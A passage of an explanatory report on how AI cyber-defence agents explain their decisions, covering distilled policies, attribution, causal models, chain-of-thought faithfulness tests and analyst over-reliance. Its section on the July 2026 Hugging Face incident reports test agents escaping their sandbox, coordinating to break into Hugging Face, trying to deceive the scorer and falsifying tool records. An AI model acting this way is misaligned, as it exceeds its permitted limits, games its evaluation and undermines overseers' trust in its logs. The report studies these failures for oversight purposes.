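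They used this difference to form a simple rule that an attacker is Meander if it scans two different machines within four steps. They also trained a small controller that learned which attacker usually follows each opening pattern. The rule and the controller each identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes. An earlier controller had been right after four steps in 76.8% of B-line episodes and in no Meander episodes.

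The effect on defence was smaller than one would expect from these figures. Replacing the earlier type of controller with the new learned one, while keeping the same specialised policies, improved the average score over 100 steps from −21.21 to −17.56 against Meander, and from −13.14 to −13.00 against B-line. Most of the improvement over the earlier system, which scored −47.60 against Meander, came from better specialised policies. The graphs were useful to the developers, but the rule inferred from them could easily fail against an attacker that starts differently.

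In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) summarised the behaviour of two finished defenders, Cardiff University's winning CAGE 2 entry and the third-placed Mindrake. They ran each for 9,000 episodes and recorded the true condition of 12 machines before every defensive action. They then compared a machine's condition before and after an action to see whether the action had achieved anything.

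In episodes with an active attacker, about 56% of the Cardiff agent's actions were attempts to remove an intruder, but fewer than one in 200 of those attempts targeted a machine where removal could work (0.26% of all its actions). CAGE 2 does not penalise pointless removals, so the agent had no incentive to avoid them. On a real network, they could interrupt programs that people were using.

Both agents also seemed to restore machines too readily. In about 65–70% of restorations, the attacker did not yet have full control, so removal would have worked and avoided the one-point penalty. Claypoole and colleagues say this response is often "overkill", but they judged it by the machine's true condition, which the defender cannot see. About one in every four or five successful break-ins gave the attacker full control immediately, and removal fails in those cases. If the defender could not tell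 the cases apart, restoring the machine may have been a sensible precaution, but a summary of actions cannot show whether it was.

The summaries also show that the defenders succeeded against attackers that wasted many moves. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the break-ins that would have given the attacker full control immediately, but about 40–45% of the attackers' attempts to gain full control were on machines they already fully controlled. Claypoole and colleagues could not reproduce the official scores exactly, although their results agreed with the general pattern.

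### Hiding information from a policy

A developer can find out what a policy responds to by hiding part of its input and running the policy again. Foley and colleagues did this with their own defenders. The policy specialised against Meander normally scored −17.71 over 100 steps. It scored −44.70 without information about which machines the attacker had scanned, and −781.23 without information about the attacker's access to each machine. SHAP also ranked the access information as more important than the scan information.

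Foley and colleagues conclude that the defenders are "aware" that they need to remove attackers, but the results show only that the policies depend on information about access. Almost any defender would do badly if it could not see which machines were compromised, so the result reveals little about this defender's particular strategy. The policy was also never trained on such incomplete input, which may have lowered its score further. An average over whole episodes does not explain why the agent restored a given machine at a given moment.

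### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Developers can train a decision tree to imitate a policy, just as they can train one to imitate a detector. This is called distillation. The hospital might get a tree that isolates a server if files are changing in bulk and a maintenance account has recently logged in, and otherwise examines it more closely.

Copying a sequence is harder than copying separate decisions because each action changes what the agent observes next. If a decision tree matches 98% of a policy's actions and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance of matching all 50 actions in an episode (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). One different action may also lead to situations that were missing from the tree's training data.

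A developer can reduce this problem by letting the tree control the simulated defence and recording what the original policy would have done in the situations the tree reaches. The developer then trains a new tree on the extra cases. It makes sense to give more weight to serious mistakes, because confusing two equally good decoys matters much less than failing to isolate a compromised server.

Some policies also have a memory, so they may respond differently to the same alert depending on what happened an hour earlier. A decision tree that uses only the latest observation cannot copy such a policy. The developer has to add facts about the past to the tree's inputs, such as the number of failed logins in the previous hour, and may leave out one that affected the policy's decision.

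None of the five studies distilled a policy into a tree. Foley and colleagues' scanning rule is as simple as a tree with one branch, but it is part of the working system, not a copy of another model. Readers can therefore see the actual rule for choosing between policies, although the policies themselves are still neural networks.

### Watching a policy form

A distilled tree shows what a policy does but not how training produced it. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) instead followed attacking agents during training. They trained the agents with both Q-learning and PPO in Microsoft's simulator CyberBattleSim, on networks of 12 to 500 machines.

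For the Q-learning agents, they tracked the Q-values and the temporal-difference error, which measures how far a prediction was from what followed:

δ = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest Q-value available in the next situation, *s*′. If the agent predicted a total of 5, received 2 and its best discounted prediction from the next situation was 6, the error would be 2 + 6 − 5 = 3. Small errors mean that the agent's predictions fit its experience, while a sudden increase suggests that something has changed.

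The attackers' preferences depended on the network. In chain-like networks of 22 and 100 machines, the Q-learning agent came to favour recovering stored passwords, but in one with 500 machines, it favoured probing machines to identify their operating systems.

Goel and colleagues also tested how an attacker adapted to two kinds of defence in the 12-machine network. One defence disabled the attacker's favourite action at two points in training. The average error rose about sevenfold the first time, but the reward dipped only briefly because the attacker found other routes. The other defence kept restoring compromised machines, each with a 30% probability, and held the attacker's reward to about 60–70% of its usual level. In this simulation, repeatedly restoring machines therefore limited the attacker more than disabling its favourite action. The result might differ in a network with fewer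 alternative routes.

The most useful finding for developers was that a PPO agent's policy showed signs of failure before its rewards did. In the 500-machine network, the policy narrowed between episodes 19 and 25 until it gave nearly all the probability to one action, while the rewards were still improving. The rewards then collapsed, and the agent's dominant action never changed from episode 28 to episode 50.

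Goel and colleagues treat the narrowing as the cause of the failure. The order of events supports this, but a stronger test would be to prevent the narrowing and check whether the rewards still collapsed. They also rate their framework's diagnostic value as high and that of SHAP and LIME as low, using criteria such as whether a method can follow changes during training. SHAP and LIME were not designed for that, which Goel and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling the methods complementary.

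This kind of explanation is mainly for people who build agents. A hospital under attack cannot see the attacking agent's Q-values, and its analyst needs to know why the defending agent has just isolated a server, not how that agent's preferences changed over 50 training episodes.

### Which earlier moments mattered

Attribution over time gives each earlier moment a share of the responsibility for a present decision or estimate. *DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) applies it to a defender that summarises recent activity as a list of numbers at each step, then estimates the stage of the intrusion from the whole sequence. The method calculates how much a slight change in each earlier summary would alter the probability of the estimated stage. It then divides each result by the total, so the shares add up to 1.

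In the hospital, the shares might be 0.6 for a maintenance login at 1:55 a.m., 0.3 for the bulk renaming at 2:48 and 0.1 for everything else. The analyst would then start with the login, even though the renaming was more recent and more obvious.

These shares explain the estimated stage but not the decision to isolate. The system separately calculates which parts of the agent's memory affected its choice of action. However, that memory is another list of learned numbers, and a high share for one of them may have no plain meaning.

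Slight changes can also be misleading. If the neural network already responds to the maintenance login as strongly as it can, a small change to the login has almost no effect on the estimate. The login may then receive a tiny share, even though removing it would reverse the estimate. A developer should therefore also remove the important events and run the model again.

### Causal models of the network and the policy

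A causal model can answer the question of what would have happened if the agent had waited. In a structural causal model, each variable depends on its direct causes and on influences that nobody observed:

*V*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(direct causes of *V*ᵢ, *U*ᵢ)

*V*ᵢ is the variable, *U*ᵢ stands for the unobserved influences, and *f*ᵢ is the rule that combines them. For the hospital, the model might represent isolation as cutting the intruder's connection, which limits how many files the intruder can encrypt. An analyst could set isolation to "no" and calculate how many more files would have been lost. Goel and colleagues consider causal methods good for reasoning about alternatives, but say they require a lot of computation and are hard to use on large problems.

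To explain a policy's decision, a causal model has to include the policy's inputs and choice as well as the network, and someone has to check the model by changing those inputs. A model of the network alone may correctly predict that waiting would have led to more encryption, even though the policy isolated the server only because it had learned to react to maintenance accounts.

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026) describes C-MADF, a system that uses a causal model to limit what an agent may do. C-MADF learns the model from past records. It starts with every variable linked to every other, then removes the link between two variables if they are no longer related once other variables are taken into account. For example, heavy disk use and bulk renaming may occur together only because file migrations cause both. C-MADF removes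 the link between them if the records include the migration schedule, but otherwise a false link may remain. It can use a variant of the method that allows for hidden causes, but this cannot recover the missing schedule.

C-MADF turns the causal model into a map of permitted steps in an investigation. An agent cannot go from the first alert to "threat mitigated" without collecting evidence. Two policies then choose among the permitted actions. One earns rewards mainly for stopping threats. The other is more cautious and earns rewards for opposing poorly supported interventions. If they disagree too much, the system refers the decision to a person.

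The study proves that if the chance of following a false link is at most ρ at every step, an investigation of *T* steps will follow at most ρ*T* false links on average. With ρ = 0.02 and 50 steps, that average is at most one. The result follows from simple addition, and it is useful only to someone who knows ρ. Measuring ρ would require knowing the true causes, which the method is meant to find.

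C-MADF's test used CICIoT2023, a public dataset of network traffic recorded from internet-connected devices in a laboratory. The system wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4–11.2% for three other detectors. Without its causal model, it wrongly flagged 59.4%. The test measured how well the system separated attacks from harmless activity, but not how well a sequence of responses contained an intrusion.

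The reported rates also imply that about 85% of the test cases were attacks. If only 10 of every 1,000 alerts were real, as in the earlier triage example, about 35% of the alarms would be real at the same error rates, compared with 99.7% in the test.

### From explaining a policy to changing it

The five studies give explanations different roles:

| Study | Agent and environment | Role of the explanation |
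|---|---|---|
| Foley and colleagues | Defenders in CybORG | Helps to design a defender, then analyses the finished policy |
| Claypoole and colleagues | Two CAGE 2 defenders | Summarises finished policies |
| Goel and colleagues | Attackers in CyberBattleSim | Monitors training without changing it |
| Phan and Bauschert | A defender in a company-style test network | Supplies scores that shape training |
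| *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | A defender tested on recorded traffic | Supplies a score that can block an action |

Phan and Bauschert train their defender with PPO to maximise this quantity:

usual reward − 0.1 × misalignment + 0.05 × explanation confidence

Misalignment is the difference between the features that most affect the policy and the features that the explanation highlights. Explanation confidence is higher when a few events hold most of the importance, when there are few important moments, and when misalignment is low. The agent therefore gains by choosing actions that the system can explain compactly.

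The test network had four zones, and a tool called Caldera ran scripted attacks on it alongside normal activity. The defender stopped 89.6% of attacks before critical stages such as data theft, compared with 84.7% for the same system trained without explanation scores. Both figures are averages over ten runs, but the study does not report how much the runs varied.

C-MADF instead calculates an Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS) for a proposed action:

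ETS = *w*₁ × clarity + *w*₂ × completeness + *w*₃ × confidence

The weights for clarity, completeness and confidence add up to 1. Clarity is higher if a few features dominate the explanation and small changes don't alter the ranking of actions. Completeness depends partly on how many similar situations the agent has met, and confidence depends partly on how far the two policies agree. If the score is below a threshold, a person decides. The study is inconsistent about whether the score also affects training. One passage includes it in the learning objective, but another says the human interface does not modify learning.

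### Does a high score show a faithful explanation?

Phan and Bauschert's results show how far training can raise a score by itself. F1 here is an average over the stages of the attack:

| Explanation scores used in training | F1 | Explanation confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.887 | 0.71 |
| Alignment only | 0.910 | 0.74 |
| Confidence only | 0.900 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.915 | 0.86 |

Adding the confidence reward to alignment raised explanation confidence by 0.12 but F1 by only 0.005, so the agent's defence hardly improved. Its explanations may still be true, but the confidence score of 0.86 is not independent evidence that they are, because the agent was rewarded for scoring highly.

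A separate measurement is more encouraging. Phan and Bauschert removed the parts of the input that an explanation had highlighted and measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction fell. This fidelity score rose from 0.62 to 0.79, although it was not a training target. Training may have made the policy rely more on the highlighted evidence. However, Phan and Bauschert do not report fidelity for alignment and confidence separately, so it is unclear which of them helped. A fall in confidence about the stage of an attack would also not show why the agent chose isolation over a milder response.

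The evidence for C-MADF's score is weaker. Its developers report that high scores go with strong evidence and agreement between the two policies, but they give no figures. Agreement is also one of the score's inputs, so part of this relationship is built in. They set the weights so that the score would match a reliability target based on correct actions, consistent causal evidence and stable decisions. Even if the score predicted correct actions perfectly, that would not show that the explanations were faithful.

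One component of clarity resembles a test of faithfulness, because it measures how closely a simple linear model matches the agent's value estimates near the case being explained. But the final score is an average, so good results on the other components can hide a poor result on this one.

The C-MADF paper also proves that blocking actions cannot increase the number of wrong, disruptive interventions. This is true of any system that only blocks actions, even one that decides by coin toss, which would prevent about half of the wrong isolations and half of the right ones. A fairer test would compare the explanation score with a simpler measure of confidence, with both sending the same number of decisions to people. The explanation score would be worth its extra complexity only if it stopped more mistakes.

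The hospital's migration shows how the system could act on a confident mistake. Bulk renaming resembles the many ransomware attacks in the training data, so the explanation is clear and there are many similar cases. If neither policy has information about the migration, both may favour isolation, in which case the score is high and the system cuts off the server without human approval. Similarly, the policy of Goel and colleagues' failing attacker was most confident when it was stuck on one action.

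A more demanding test would check explanations against a known cause. Developers could build a simulated network in which only intruders use maintenance accounts at night, then train one agent with explanation scores and one without. They would first remove the account's logins and rerun the same events to confirm that each agent reacts to the account. A faithful explanation should then name the account. If the agent trained with the scores gave bulk renaming as its reason and still received a high score, the score would have failed to measure faithfulness. Neither of the 2026 studies reports such a test.

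## Can an agent built on a language model explain itself?

A language-model agent can give a reason in plain English for anything it does, but the reason may leave out what led to the action. The agent's written reasoning can still be valuable evidence of its purpose if someone checks it against the agent's actions. Investigators did this on a large scale after agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

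Suppose the hospital's defensive agent runs on a language model and isolates the laboratory server at 2:50 a.m. The analyst has four possible sources of explanation:

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss | Use during an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace, written before the action | The goal, the options and the facts the model wrote down | Any influence the model did not write down | Yes, if it is short and she checks its facts |
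| Explanation requested afterwards | An answer to her own question, such as why the agent did not suspend an account | What led to the action, because the model generates new text | Yes, as a list of things to check |
| Log of tool calls and their effects | What the agent did, in what order, and what changed | The purpose, and any action outside the log | Yes, especially for deciding what to undo |
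| Readings of the model's internal activity | Information the model held but did not write down | Whether that information affected the action | Rarely, because it takes preparation and access to the model |

### Testing a reasoning trace

The usual test of faithfulness changes something that influences the answer, then checks whether the trace mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
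2. Ask again, but add a hint that points to C, such as a note that an expert chose C.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to C.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the hint.

If the answer changes in 300 cases and the trace mentions the hint in 60 of them, the mention rate is 20%. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a careful tester repeats the first step to estimate how many of the changes are due to chance.

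In the hospital, if removing the maintenance account's login from a replay stops the isolation, a faithful trace should mention the login.

Published results on such tests are poor. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic that tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before answering. The rate at which these models mentioned a hint they had used was often below 20%. Averaged over six kinds of hint, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both now old models.

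*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows how training can lead a model to leave out of its reasoning traces what influenced its answers. The researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems that each came with a suggested answer. The suggestion was correct 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong suggestions, but its traces seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training method each substantially increased how often the traces mentioned the suggestions.

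Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the hint affected the answer through the written reasoning, since the model might respond to the hint directly and mention it only in passing. The same study therefore altered the hint in either the question or the written reasoning, and compared how much each change affected the answer.

Other tests alter the trace itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after the second half of a trace is removed, the model did not need that half. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses corrupted steps that still read naturally, and reports that faithfulness declines along the chain. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* links the result to task difficulty, as a model may need its trace for some tasks but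 not others.

These tests can exaggerate how much a model depends on its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of a reasoning trace changes a model's behaviour, separately from any effect of the content. The researchers corrected for this by comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler text. As an invented example, if filler changes 22% of decisions and removing the real reasoning changes 30%, only about 8 percentage points are due to what the reasoning said. After the correction, their model still depended on its reasoning, but only modestly.

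It is unclear how far these findings apply to cyber agents. Most hint tests use short questions that a model can often answer without writing out its reasoning. An intrusion or an investigation takes hundreds of steps, and the agent has to keep its plan somewhere, so it probably relies more on its traces. The traces may well reflect the overall plan accurately but be less reliable about small influences, such as one login that tipped the decision towards isolation.

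The reasoning of newer models is not necessarily easier to follow. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, though that comparison used only one kind of hint. In September 2026, OpenAI stated in its model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack, that the model's traces were substantially less reliable to monitor than those of earlier models.

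### Asking the agent afterwards

The analyst could ask the agent why it isolated the server, which is quick and lets her choose the question. But the model answers by generating new text. If the software has not kept the original trace, the model can only infer a reason from the log, much as an outsider would.

Even a model that still has its reasoning trace may give the wrong reason for its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by planting a hint at the start of a model's own reasoning. The researchers first recorded what the model normally included in its answer to a question, then asked the same question with the hint in place and checked whether an expected item disappeared. Since nothing else had changed, they could attribute the omission to the hint. They then asked the model to explain the omission. As the title indicates, the hints affected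 the answers, but the models' explanations did not acknowledge this.

When an analyst asks an agent to explain an action, the most useful parts of the answer are the claims the analyst can check. If the agent says that no maintenance was planned, the analyst can check with the IT department. But the answer does not show that the agent considered maintenance before it acted.

### Reading the model's internal activity

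While a language model generates text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small model that tries to predict some fact from them. Developers record the activations, *h*, in many cases where they know the answer, and then fit weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that this score is positive when the fact is true:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

A developer might train a probe to detect whether the hospital agent's model is treating an event as maintenance. If the probe's score is high but the trace describes ransomware, the trace is missing something important.

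Another method, the sparse autoencoder, works without the developer choosing the fact in advance. It splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People then look at the text that activates each feature and try to give it a name, such as "night-time login". Only some features have an obvious meaning.

*Why2Speak* applied probes to a model that decides whether to intervene in a conversation. The researchers used one set to study whether the model would intervene. To study why, they used probes at several points in the reasoning to compare the type of intervention recorded in the source data with the type stated in the written reasoning. This comparison is worthwhile because the written reasoning had a modest effect in their other tests, so much of the decision may not depend on its wording.

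However, the recorded type describes what the conversation called for, which may differ from what caused the model to act. A probe that recovers the type from the model's activations shows that they contain this information. To show that the model used it, a developer would have to alter those activations and see whether the decision changed.

*Why2Speak* did not test a cyber agent. Outside investigators could not use probes on the main model in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers. A hospital that rents a model over the internet normally has no access to its activations either. Probes could help during an incident only if the supplier had built and tested them beforehand.

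### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws they were given. An agent passes a task by retrieving a flag, a piece of data that serves as proof of a break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Some tasks were impossible because the given flaw did not allow a break-in.

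OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sealed environment, but agents found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

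The warnings came from records of what agents did, and they began before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool accurately reported unusual network activity, but staff still had to work out what it meant. They traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. OpenAI says the leaders of its incident response did not recognise the significance of the messages at the time.

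### Reconstructing the agents' motives

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts containing both the agents' actions and their raw reasoning. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could compare what an agent told others with what it wrote in its own reasoning and what it did next.

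They first had to check how complete their transcripts were. An early set of about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. To test the final set, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. They estimate that the final set covers slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

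They also had to work out the order of events, because the transcripts did not give a time for each action. They used the moments when an agent had looked up the time, and they estimated the rest. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but a few estimates were off by hours.

About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. To study why, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. One agent could have several purposes:

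| Apparent purpose | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer (the software that marks the test) or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
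| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling agent had to choose one main purpose, it chose the scorer in about 60% of cases and solutions or other agents' records in about 30%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's report instead emphasises that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

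The agents' earlier actions support the scorer explanation. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Many had also concluded that their own task was impossible, so a stolen solution would have been little use to them. But most agents showed an interest in both purposes, which Wijk and colleagues acknowledge were often hard to separate.

The agents already had a way to produce the flags, yet they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. This would look senseless in a log, but the traces explain it. They show that the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so submitting the flag would have been enough.

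Reading the raw traces also corrected an early public account. In late July, before the outside review, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. In a check of only 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One agent then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a search of the full set, they found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried.

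### How sure the investigators were

Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels in the table carefully, so the exact counts are uncertain. The large gap between 97 and 21 is more informative than the small one between 97 and 89.

The traces may also understate the influence of other agents. Only 25 of the 100 agents gave an assignment as a reason and 21 gave helping others, yet over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack quickly. They may all have had the same idea about the scorer, or seeing others attack may have influenced many that never mentioned it. A test similar to the hint tests could check this by replaying an agent's run without the messages to see whether it still joins. The investigators could not do this with the main model because they had no access to it.

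The action records were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified tool records in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements conflict unless they refer to different logs. Either way, they support the earlier recommendation to keep an agent's records where it cannot rewrite them.

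OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates and could remove confidential material, though the investigators state that they note wherever anything important to their conclusions is missing. The inquiry did not cover how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months.

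### Causes that a trace may not mention

OpenAI examined the training and found that agents had sometimes earned a reward after getting around a restriction, and that attempts to probe forbidden parts of their surroundings became more common during one training run. The training may have strengthened a habit that later contributed to the attack. An agent's trace from July could accurately record its immediate goal without including any of this history, just as a person may not know where a habit came from.

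OpenAI also ran a new test with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. An experiment like this is better evidence of a cause than a stated motive is. However, OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the test does not show which mattered more, and the figure comes from OpenAI's own tests.

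### When a language model is the analyst

A hospital might also use one language model to explain what another has done. The Hugging Face investigators had to do this because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

The results needed a lot of correction. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious code change with a harmless description, the analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had overstated the problem.

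Wijk and colleagues concluded that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which may have made their own account too charitable. They also could not rule out deliberate deception, because the same model had taken part in the attack. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read all the material in the time available.

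This checks an analyst's claims about other agents, not a defender's reasons for its own actions. Phan and colleagues' automatic check of incident reports is closer to defence, but it does not show whether the stated reason caused the decision.

During an incident, the hospital analyst has time only for a simpler check. Suppose the trace contains "No maintenance is scheduled." She can search the log for a request to the maintenance calendar. If there is none, and nobody gave the agent the schedule, the claim has no basis and she should call IT before relying on it. If the agent checked the calendar and found it empty, the claim has some basis, although the migration may be missing from the calendar.

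## Do explanations help operators decide better?

There is little evidence so far that explanations help security analysts make better decisions. Analysts often say they want explanations, and small experiments suggest that some ways of presenting a reason work better than others. But an explanation can lead people to accept a system's mistakes, and the main studies of working analysts did not measure how often that happens.

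### The outcomes that matter

Four outcomes show whether an explanation has helped an operator:

- Correct decisions: how often she does the right thing, whether that means accepting or rejecting a recommendation.
- Time taken: how long she needs to decide.
- Errors caught: the share of the system's wrong recommendations that she rejects.
- Suitable trust: whether she relies on the system more when it is right than when it is wrong.

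Operators can like an explanation and still make a bad decision because of it. The hospital analyst might find "Bulk renaming of files, server isolated" clear and convincing, and so leave the server disconnected when the renaming was only part of a legitimate migration.

Developers still often aim for users' approval. In *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, a poster about a British defence research programme, Revell (2023) writes that explanations are meant to increase user satisfaction, confidence and acceptance of autonomous decisions. Revell also warns evaluators to judge an agent's performance separately from its explanations. People may praise an explanation because the agent did well, or dislike a truthful one because it exposed a bad decision. Dhanuka and Rastogi called their graph explanations helpful based on feedback from peers and their own analysis, but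 did not measure any analyst's decisions.

*Improving cybersecurity through explainable artificial intelligence* (Oriaro and Mishra, 2025) reviewed 169 studies. About 92% reported how accurately the system detected threats, 31% reported analysts' trust ratings and 24% reported response times. Only 42 of the studies involved practitioners. These figures are rough because the review's counts of screened papers do not add up. The review also reports that explanations made responses 30–40% faster, but does not make clear what the underlying studies compared.

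### How accuracy can rise while oversight gets worse

In an example with invented numbers, a system makes 1,000 recommendations and is right 90% of the time. Without explanations, analysts accept 85% of its correct recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
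| Correct recommendations accepted, out of 900 | 765 | 855 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| System's errors caught | 50% | 20% |

The explanations improve the overall result, but the analysts now miss 80 of the system's errors instead of 50. This is over-reliance, or accepting a system's output when it is wrong. The analysts have also become worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for the two has shrunk from 35 percentage points to 15.

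The explanations prevent 90 wrong rejections but add 30 wrong acceptances, so they do more harm than good if a wrong acceptance is more than three times as harmful as a wrong rejection. If the system recommends closing alerts as harmless, a wrong rejection wastes a few minutes and a wrong acceptance may let an intruder stay, so the explanations would probably do more harm than good. If it recommends isolating servers, a wrong rejection may let ransomware spread, and the explanations could be worth having.

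The benefit also depends on how accurate the system is. With the same acceptance rates, explanations raise the number of correct decisions only if the system is right more than 75% of the time. If a new kind of attack cut its accuracy to 60%, analysts would decide correctly 71% of the time without explanations and 65% with them.

An analyst who accepted everything would be right 90% of the time, more often than either group in the table, but would catch no errors. If a study reports only overall accuracy, an operator who has stopped checking could therefore appear to perform best.

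### What analysts say they want

Early research on explanations in security operations centres collected opinions. In *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported a centre, and showed them an alert from a hand-written rule and a similar alert from a neural network. The neural network's alert was shown in three versions, one without an explanation, one explained with LIME and one explained with SHAP. LIME and SHAP each listed the three features that had influenced the score most.

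The participants saw no advantage in analysis time for either kind of alert. Many wanted to know more about the model as a whole than LIME and SHAP could tell them, which surprised the researchers. One participant liked that the methods pointed to features he or she would never have thought of checking.

That enthusiasm is not enough to show that explanations help analysts decide better. One of the listed features was a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. Its value can depend on how someone set up the machine that sent the traffic, so it could be a shortcut of the kind Jacobs and colleagues found in other detectors. The interviews did not test whether checking such a feature would lead an analyst to the right answer.

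Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people working in security operations and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and gave evidence. One analyst thought that extra information with 60% accuracy could still save time in about 60% of cases. That may be right about the time saved, but the other 40% could include a missed intrusion.

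The interviews are more useful for learning when people read explanations. Analysts skipped long ones while sorting alerts, but wanted more detail later for reports and investigations. They also wanted to know how separate alerts formed one incident. Rastogi and colleagues draw a curve on which trust rises with moderate detail and falls when there is too much. They built it by scoring interview remarks, so its peak is the level of detail at which analysts said they trusted a system most, which may not be the level at which they would judge it most accurately.

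Language-model assistants raise the same concern. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but rejected them for detecting and analysing incidents. Over-reliance was one of their main concerns. Security teams have long complained about false alarms, but these practitioners expected that delegating more work to language models would cause people to miss real attacks.

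### A tool that analysts rarely opened

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of an explanation tool in live work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The tool used a version of SHAP to rank the features behind each verdict from a malware classifier for documents. A team of 11 analysts dealt with the classifier's alerts, and the researchers recorded the team's activity for 36 days before adding the tool and 43 days afterwards.

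The classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them for further investigation. Nine of these came before the new tool arrived, when an older explanation was available, and eight came after. The analysts opened an explanation for two of the promoted alerts in each period. Nyre-Yu and colleagues found no improvement in decisions. Only one of the 11 analysts answered their survey about trust.

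These numbers are too small to show whether the explanations would have helped people who read them. Analysts agreed with the classifier in 15 of the 16 promoted cases where it gave a definite verdict, but agreement does not show that either was right. The average time to close a case in which someone opened an explanation rose from 85 to 724 minutes, but each average covers only two cases, and one case in the second average stayed open for nearly a day.

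Analysts made little use of the tool partly because it was in a different program from the one where they recorded their conclusions, and because some had missed the training. More importantly, they had little reason to study how one detector reached its result when they could examine the suspicious file itself. Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that their basic assumption, that understanding the model would help analysts sort alerts, was false. The people who maintained the classifier were more interested in how it reached its results, because their job was to find and correct its mistakes.

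The deployment also shows why average accuracy can mislead. Other tools had already dealt with the obvious malware, so analysts received the harder cases, often with contradictory verdicts from different detectors. A system that is right 90% of the time overall may be right much less often on the cases that reach an analyst.

### Controlled studies of alerts

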